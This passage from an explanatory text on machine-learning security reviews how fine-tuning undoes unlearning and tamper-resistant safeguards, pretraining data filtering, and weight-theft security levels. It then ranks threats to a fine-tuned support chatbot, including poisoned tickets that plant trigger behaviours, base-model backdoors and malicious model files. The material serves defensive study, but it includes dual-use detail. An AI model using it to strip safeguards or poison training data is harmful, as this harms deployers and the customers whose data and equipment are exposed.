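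Some of the attacks trained the models on biology papers, so the models might have learned some of the answers afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) addresses this by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others, like question 2 in the example above. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached more than 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not prevent this recovery, even when it reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%. The paper concludes that most of the information "was hidden, not removed from the weights".

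Removed content can return without an attack. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can restore it even when that data shares no examples with the removed data, and attributes this mainly to similar syntax in the two datasets. If the hospital trains a purchased model on discharge letters, it could therefore restore content that the vendor had removed.

Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lightly retrains 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The score on the removed subjects rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a newer variant. Versions whose general behaviour had changed greatly recovered little, but only because they had already stopped working properly. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method also degrades after a single epoch of retraining on the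 removed data.

There has been some progress in limiting relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had forgotten the same amount before the attack, and finds that adding its technique consistently reduces how much they relearn. The technique's developers ran these tests themselves, and the history of tamper-resistant training shows why independent tests matter.

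### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary safety training looks for weights w at which the model behaves safely. *Tamper-resistant training* looks for weights that stay safe after an attacker has trained on them. In outline, it minimises

ordinary loss at w + β · harm at A(w)

where A(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack and β sets how much the second term counts. The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker may choose different ones.

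*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method of this kind. Its developers tested it against 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology knowledge, most of them 500 steps long, and reported that it withstood far more than earlier safeguards did. They acknowledged that its resistance varied when an attacker trained only a small set of parameters or used some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

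Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough independent test, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models, including five with added defences, in nine ways. For each pair of model and attack, they searched through 40 settings, as a competent attacker would. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (full and convincing compliance). They excluded any result where the attack lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, because a compliant model is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its knowledge.

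For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The published TAR model did best among the defended models, and its worst result was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without the defence. But it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average result of the malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four of the other defences changed this average by at most 0.04 on two of the models.

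Some defences did help against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data with 2% harmful examples. Once tuned against this attack, a method called Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. These defences may therefore be useful for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can enforce such limits, but nobody can enforce them on a person who has the weights.

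These tests covered refusals, whereas TAR's developers had mainly tested knowledge, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, other evidence agrees with the independent tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find resistance to a few hundred at best. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this type leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

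### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learns something, the attacker has no switch to turn back on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons). They used two filters:

1. A program looked for technical terms from a list, and let through every document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
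2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which were really about the unwanted subject.

The stricter version skipped the second step and removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained two or more listed terms. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

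They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, but had no such effect on the filtered models. These results follow the same pattern as models A and B.

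Running ten thousand steps is not hard in itself, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to obtain. Building the biology dataset they used and its companions cost over $200,000, and a genuinely dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. They admit nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removed more unwanted knowledge for the same loss of useful knowledge, and the advantage of filtering grew with model size. The paper warns that the trend could reverse in models much larger than 7 billion parameters, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through. A filter that catches 99.9% of a million unwanted documents still misses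 a thousand. That would be more than enough to train in a simple backdoor, although a body of scientific knowledge presumably takes far more examples to learn.

### What filtering does not cover

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to read it.

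Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for dispositions. In studies that removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can't work out a precise scientific fact without the few documents that contain it, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any text. If so, a filter would do little to stop the hospital's model from obeying a request to forge a letter.

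Adding documents with deliberately wrong biology worked no better than leaving the facts out, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test.

The main result comes from one subject and one model size, and it relies on multiple-choice questions instead of real tasks. A stronger attack might also recover more than the ones the team tried.

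### Protecting the file

A developer that doesn't intend to publish a model can try to prevent theft. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including guessing passwords, bribery, armed break-ins, distillation and model extraction. It then defines five *security levels* (SL) by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
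|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
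| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It based the levels on literature and interviews with about 30 experts, and nobody has tested them experimentally. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the last two. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

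Hardware limits on output protect larger models better. The largest models take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, an attacker would need more than 11 days to copy out a terabyte, which gives the owner time to notice. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and could be copied out in under five hours. It also fits on a cheap memory stick. The hospital would gain more from limiting who can read the file, which is the main focus of SL3.

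Protecting the weights doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to these methods and lists 44 ways of stealing them. A training technique is harder to guard than a file because an employee can reveal it in a short conversation.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation, the speaker describes RAND's levels and then gives their own estimate, because the information isn't public. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but a customer or regulator can't check a level that the developer doesn't state. Pretraining filters have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

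### Publishing cannot be undone

If a customer gets past a hosted model's refusals, the owner may be able to prevent lasting consequences by blocking the account, adding a filter or withdrawing the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that these controls don't apply to published weights.

A threat model for published weights has to make stronger assumptions about the attacker. The attacker can make any number of attempts, and nobody else sees the failures. The attempts can continue for years, so a safeguard must withstand methods invented after the release. Anyone who removes a safeguard can upload the altered copy for others to use, so the effort an attack takes matters much less than it does for a service, where each attacker has to get past the controls separately.

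*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the first attack may also become easier once AI models can do the engineering work. It treats tamper resistance as a way to make attacks harder, and describes the current barriers as very low.

A developer should therefore attack its own model in this way before publishing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* finds little evidence in public documents that leading developers of open models fully measure what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. These tests are also useful for hosted models. In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more capability than the best prompt attack, so they can give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve.

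If the hospital wants to share its drafting model with a partner, it faces the same decision on a smaller scale. It can ask the partner to delete the file later but can't verify that no copy remains. Before sending the file, the hospital should fine-tune a copy and check whether the model produces patients' details again. If it does, the hospital can offer the partner a login instead, or train a new model without the sensitive letters.

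## Ranking the threats to one deployed system

A company rarely has the time or money to deal with every threat at once, so it has to rank them. Suppose an internet provider downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it for three epochs on 20,000 customer support tickets, each containing a customer's message and a staff reply. The chatbot answers customers in text, without returning probabilities, and can't issue refunds or change accounts.

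### What the training facts change

Customers write half of every training example and later write the chatbot's input, so an attacker with a customer account can plant a trigger and then use it. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a model switch languages, while making it produce hidden tool calls needed about 1,000. If the tickets cover one year, an attacker could plant 250 poisoned tickets (1.25% of the data) by submitting about one per working day. With 32 tickets in a batch, about 620 of the 1,875 gradient steps would include at least one poisoned ticket.

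The attacker can't write the staff's replies, though. If the provider computes the loss only on those replies, the attacker needs staff to answer the planted tickets in a particular way. Staff would not reply with gibberish or a stranger's web address, but they might well promise a refund.

The model trains on every ticket three times, which raises the risk of training-data extraction and membership inference. If a customer wrote ten tickets with the same address in each, the model trains on that address 30 times. It then gets no further training that might weaken what it memorized.

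Anyone can download the base model's weights, so an attacker can use them to search for misleading prompts offline and then try those prompts on the chatbot. The base model is also a convenient reference for membership inference, but the attacker would still need the chatbot's probabilities. But public base weights make the chatbot less attractive to copy, because a rival could fine-tune the same base model on its own tickets.

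The base model's developer has not published its pretraining data, so the provider can't rule out a backdoor from pretraining. Fine-tuning for three epochs on ordinary tickets might weaken such a backdoor without removing it.

### A first ranking

Each threat's score in the table is its likelihood multiplied by its harm, both rated low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The ratings are judgements, and the scores are used only to rank the threats. When scores are equal, the threat with the cheaper control comes first.

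| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Main control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' details appear in answers | Medium | High | 6 | Remove personal details before training | Good for repeated details, weaker for details in a single ticket |
| Customers poison the tickets | Medium | Medium | 4 | Limit the tickets used per account; keep records for retraining | Good for simple behaviours, but from experiments |
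| The downloaded file contains malicious code | Low | High | 3 | Open it on an isolated machine first | Confirmed cases |
| Somebody steals the fine-tuned weights | Low | High | 3 | Let very few people read the file | Mostly expert opinion |
| Prompts get round the chatbot's instructions | High | Low | 3 | Have staff confirm any promise | Good in general; transfer from this base model untested |
| The base model has a backdoor | Low | Medium | 2 | Choose a trusted source; scan the weights | Experiments, mostly on small models |
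| Membership inference | Low | Low | 1 | Return text only | Good for attacks that use probabilities |
| A rival copies the chatbot | Low | Low | 1 | Limit requests per account | Mostly companies' own claims |

Membership inference ranks low because it would reveal only that somebody once contacted their internet provider. The rating for the likelihood of a backdoor in the base model is the least certain, because it isn't based on any count of backdoored public models.

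Several of these controls don't involve the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) recommends looking for controls along the whole course of an attack, including recovery. It cites Shan and colleagues, who used digital forensics to improve recovery after a poisoning attack rather than prevent one. Marshall and colleagues likewise ask reviewers whether they could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset. If the provider stores the account and date of every ticket, it can discard a suspicious account's tickets and fine-tune the base model again, which takes little compute with only 20,000 tickets.

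Filtering out unusual tickets could make the model worse for customers who write in a less common language or own an old router. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, defences against poisoning can have this effect on minority groups in the data.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows how the scores change if the provider trains for one epoch, uses differential privacy, publishes the fine-tuned weights, or gives the chatbot a tool that runs commands. Each column changes only one fact about the original system.

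| Threat | Original | One epoch | Private training | Published weights | Command tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' details in answers | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Poisoned tickets | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Malicious file | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stolen weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Misleading prompts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Backdoor in the base model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Membership inference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
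| Copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |

With one epoch, the model has fewer chances to memorise a ticket, so poisoning becomes the top-ranked threat. The 250 poisoned tickets now affect only about 207 steps, but that is probably still enough to teach the model a simple behaviour. A customer with many tickets is still more exposed than the others.

Suppose that private training protects each customer as a whole, with a small ε. An attacker who sends 250 tickets from one account then has no more influence than any other customer. The guarantee also means that poisoning will almost never produce a planted behaviour that would almost never arise otherwise. But an attacker with 250 accounts would multiply ε by 250, which leaves no useful guarantee. The score of 2 therefore depends on new accounts costing money, and it would go back to 4 if anybody could submit a ticket without an account. Private training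 also adds noise, which lowers the model's quality and may lead it to invent contract terms.

If the provider publishes the fine-tuned weights, anyone can calculate the probability the model assigns to a guessed address and compare it with the probability under the public base model, which makes both extraction and membership inference easier. Theft and copying of the model no longer matter, because the weights are already public.

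Giving the chatbot a tool that runs commands, perhaps to restart a customer's router, changes the ranking most. A misleading prompt that once produced an embarrassing sentence could now damage equipment, so the score for misleading prompts rises from 3 to 9. Any control should therefore limit what the tool can do, whatever the chatbot writes. Poisoned tickets also become more harmful, but their score falls because the attacker would probably need about 1,000 of them, or 5% of the data, and still couldn't write the staff's half of each ticket.

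### A rule for judging controls

A control should lower a rating only if somebody has tested it under realistic conditions. A useful test meets four conditions:

1. The attack is adaptive.
2. The scale is realistic, including the size of the model and dataset and the number of attempts.
3. The results include the false-positive rate, which is how often the control reacts to something harmless.
4. The results include the cost in money, time and quality.

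Tests against fixed attacks mislead because somebody chose those attacks before the control existed, whereas a real attacker can choose afterwards. Suppose an attack has 20 variants and a control stops 19 of them. A tester who tries one at random has a 95% chance of seeing the control succeed, but an attacker who tries all 20 gets through. In practice, the test often overstates the control's strength even more, because the developers kept adjusting the control until it stopped the attacks they had.

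A control can also disrupt an attacker's search without removing what the attacker is looking for. If a classifier rounds its score to a whole number, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the score the same, so the measured gradient is zero. An attack that follows gradients then stops, but the inputs that would change the answer still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem in published defences against adversarial examples. The researchers used three techniques designed for this problem to get round seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

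### Malicious model files

Malicious code in a downloaded model file is a threat however the model was trained. Many models come in Pickle, a Python storage format that can run code as soon as a program opens the file. That code could steal the provider's documents even if nothing is wrong with the model's weights. Safer formats reduce the danger but don't remove it. In 2025, an attack on Keras, a popular machine learning library, ran code from a file format that people had considered safe.

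In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that opens a model and monitors the model's actions on the computer. They ran about 1,600 models to learn which actions are normal for each library, and checked the lists by hand. The scanner flags any other action, such as a network connection while a model loads from a local disk.

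A scan of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. That is about one file in 3,400, although the scan may have missed others. The rate is presumably much lower for a well-known developer's official files, which is why the ranking lists a malicious file as low likelihood.

This study shows how to apply the four conditions:

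- *Adaptive attack.* The scanner caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including four that used a flaw nobody had publicly disclosed. But the attackers in these tests weren't trying to evade it. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that it would withstand malicious code written to escape monitoring, and they know of no model file that contains such code.
- *Scale.* The number of files is realistic. However, the large scan covered only the loading of each file, and left out files over 16 gigabytes and those that needed extra software.
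- *False positives.* There were none in the large scan. On a separate set of 334 files, the rates of five other tools ranged from 0.4% to 42.5%.
- *Cost.* On a laptop, scanning added a few seconds per file. Supporting a new library takes an experienced analyst one or two days.

The false-positive rate matters because malicious files are rare. ModelScan, one of the other tools, wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless files in the smaller set. At that rate, it would flag about 9,900 harmless files and about 20 malicious ones in the large collection, and few companies would check them all.

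The comparison between tools also depends on what counts as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 files as harmless, for example because they only printed a message. Their scanner missed 21 of 80 malicious files under the original labels and none under the new ones. Since the scanner's resistance to an adaptive attack is unknown, the provider should scan the file and also open it on an isolated machine.

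### What attackers have done

Confirmed cases are harder to find for most other threats in the ranking. The attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal were real, but none involved a hidden trigger in a fine-tuned language model, so the ratings for poisoned tickets and for a backdoor in the base model are based on experiments, not confirmed incidents. Such attacks may still have happened, because backdoors are easy to miss and a company that found one might not disclose it.

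*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners, reports that poisoning and evasion (misleading a finished model with altered inputs) occur in practice. The survey relies on respondents' own accounts, so it doesn't establish how common the attacks are.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could access. The internet provider would have been fairly typical of the respondents. Of those surveyed, 48.1% fine-tuned other people's models, and the most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders only send queries and see outputs. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. That figure understates the opportunity for poisoning, because among those who kept their data closed, 10% took more than three quarters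 of it from public sources. Outsiders likewise can't open the provider's ticket dataset, but they wrote much of it.

The survey also criticises research on poisoning for assuming too much access. Of 16 papers it considers, 13 let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data and the other three allowed even more. Few real attackers control that much, so the criticism of these older papers is fair. But later experiments found that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, whatever their share of the data, so an attacker with 1.25% of the tickets could still be a threat to the provider.

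A lack of reports may also mean that few companies are looking for attacks. In a 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson cited a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern is general, the staff who train a model may be less likely than the security team to suspect an attack.

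Incident databases can't provide a rate either. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) links 320 reports from the public AI Incident Database to 47 companies. Journalists, users and researchers submit these reports, which also cover problems such as discrimination and misinformation. The reports can show what has gone wrong with similar products, but their number depends on what people notice and choose to submit.

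### Whether attackers need gradients

Some researchers object that the field studies attacks nobody carries out. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make the best-known case, drawing on 100 evasive phishing pages and an anti-phishing contest from 2021. According to the paper's abstract, there is abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, and security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, whose gradients outsiders can't see. A company might draw this conclusion:

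1. Attackers take the cheapest route that works.
2. Simple tricks are cheaper than calculating gradients.
3. So a company needs to defend only against simple tricks.

The first premise is reasonable, and Apruzzese and colleagues rightly call for threat models that account for costs. The second is often true, but the gap is smaller when the base model is public, as the provider's is. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because blocking the simple tricks changes which route is cheapest.

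Attackers can also do much of what gradients allow without using them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The researchers assume that this attacker otherwise searches like one with gradients. Under this assumption, gradients mainly save effort by showing which changes are most worth trying. A control that only hides the gradient would leave the random search available, so the provider should test its controls against both kinds of search.

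This dispute matters little for the two highest-ranked threats to the original chatbot. An attacker can look for customers' details by asking the chatbot questions, and can poison the tickets by submitting complaints. When the tickets are poisoned, the provider's own training program calculates the gradients.

### FRAME, a published scoring method

The multiplication used above is crude, and researchers have proposed more systematic methods. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe one for owners who know their own system but not the research on attacks. It works as follows:

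1. The owner chooses a type of attacker and answers 33 questions about the system, the attacker's opportunities and the severity of each kind of harm.
2. For each attack, the program multiplies the relevant answers to get a feasibility score and rescales it to between 0 and 1.
3. It estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments on similar systems, and uses looser matches when it finds no close one.
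4. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. If an attack can take both a digital and a physical form, it combines the two likelihoods.
5. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10.

An attack with a feasibility of 0.6, a success rate of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8 would score 2.4 out of 10.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including one that ranks product reviews. The systems' owners generally agreed with the results, and three experts gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But the experts had seen FRAME's output before giving their ratings. A stricter test would compare FRAME's threat ranking with one the experts made before seeing it.

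FRAME's questions cover some facts about training, such as how often the owner retrains the model and whether retraining starts from scratch. They don't cover the number of epochs, the number of poisoned records an attacker could add, the origin of the base model or the use of differential privacy. The provider's answers and scores would therefore stay the same if it cut training from three epochs to one or switched to differentially private training. The scores would reflect the other two changes, because publishing the weights gives the attacker complete knowledge of the model and a command tool makes wrong outputs more harmful.

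The original chatbot doesn't fit the questionnaire well either. The attacker knows every weight of the base model but not the fine-tuned ones, and the questionnaire has no answer between "known architecture" and "complete knowledge". The choice matters because FRAME normally scores every white-box attack zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge. It does score attacks that transfer from a substitute model, so it wouldn't miss the threat entirely.

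The success rates are also limited by the data behind them. Over half of the publications in FRAME's dataset concern computer vision. 94% of its records on language are attacks on integrity, which leaves little evidence about the extraction of customers' details. A language model compiled the records from published papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

FRAME can also adjust an attack's score to account for a control. In the product-review example, the highest-ranked attack, with a score of 5.984, was to keep rewriting a review until the system ranked it highly. Shapira and colleagues supposed that the owner had trained the model on examples of such attacks. They multiplied the score by the attack success rate that published studies report after this kind of training, which reduced it to 1.795. If those studies used only fixed attacks, and not attacks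 adapted to the trained model, the lower score would make the system look safer than it is.
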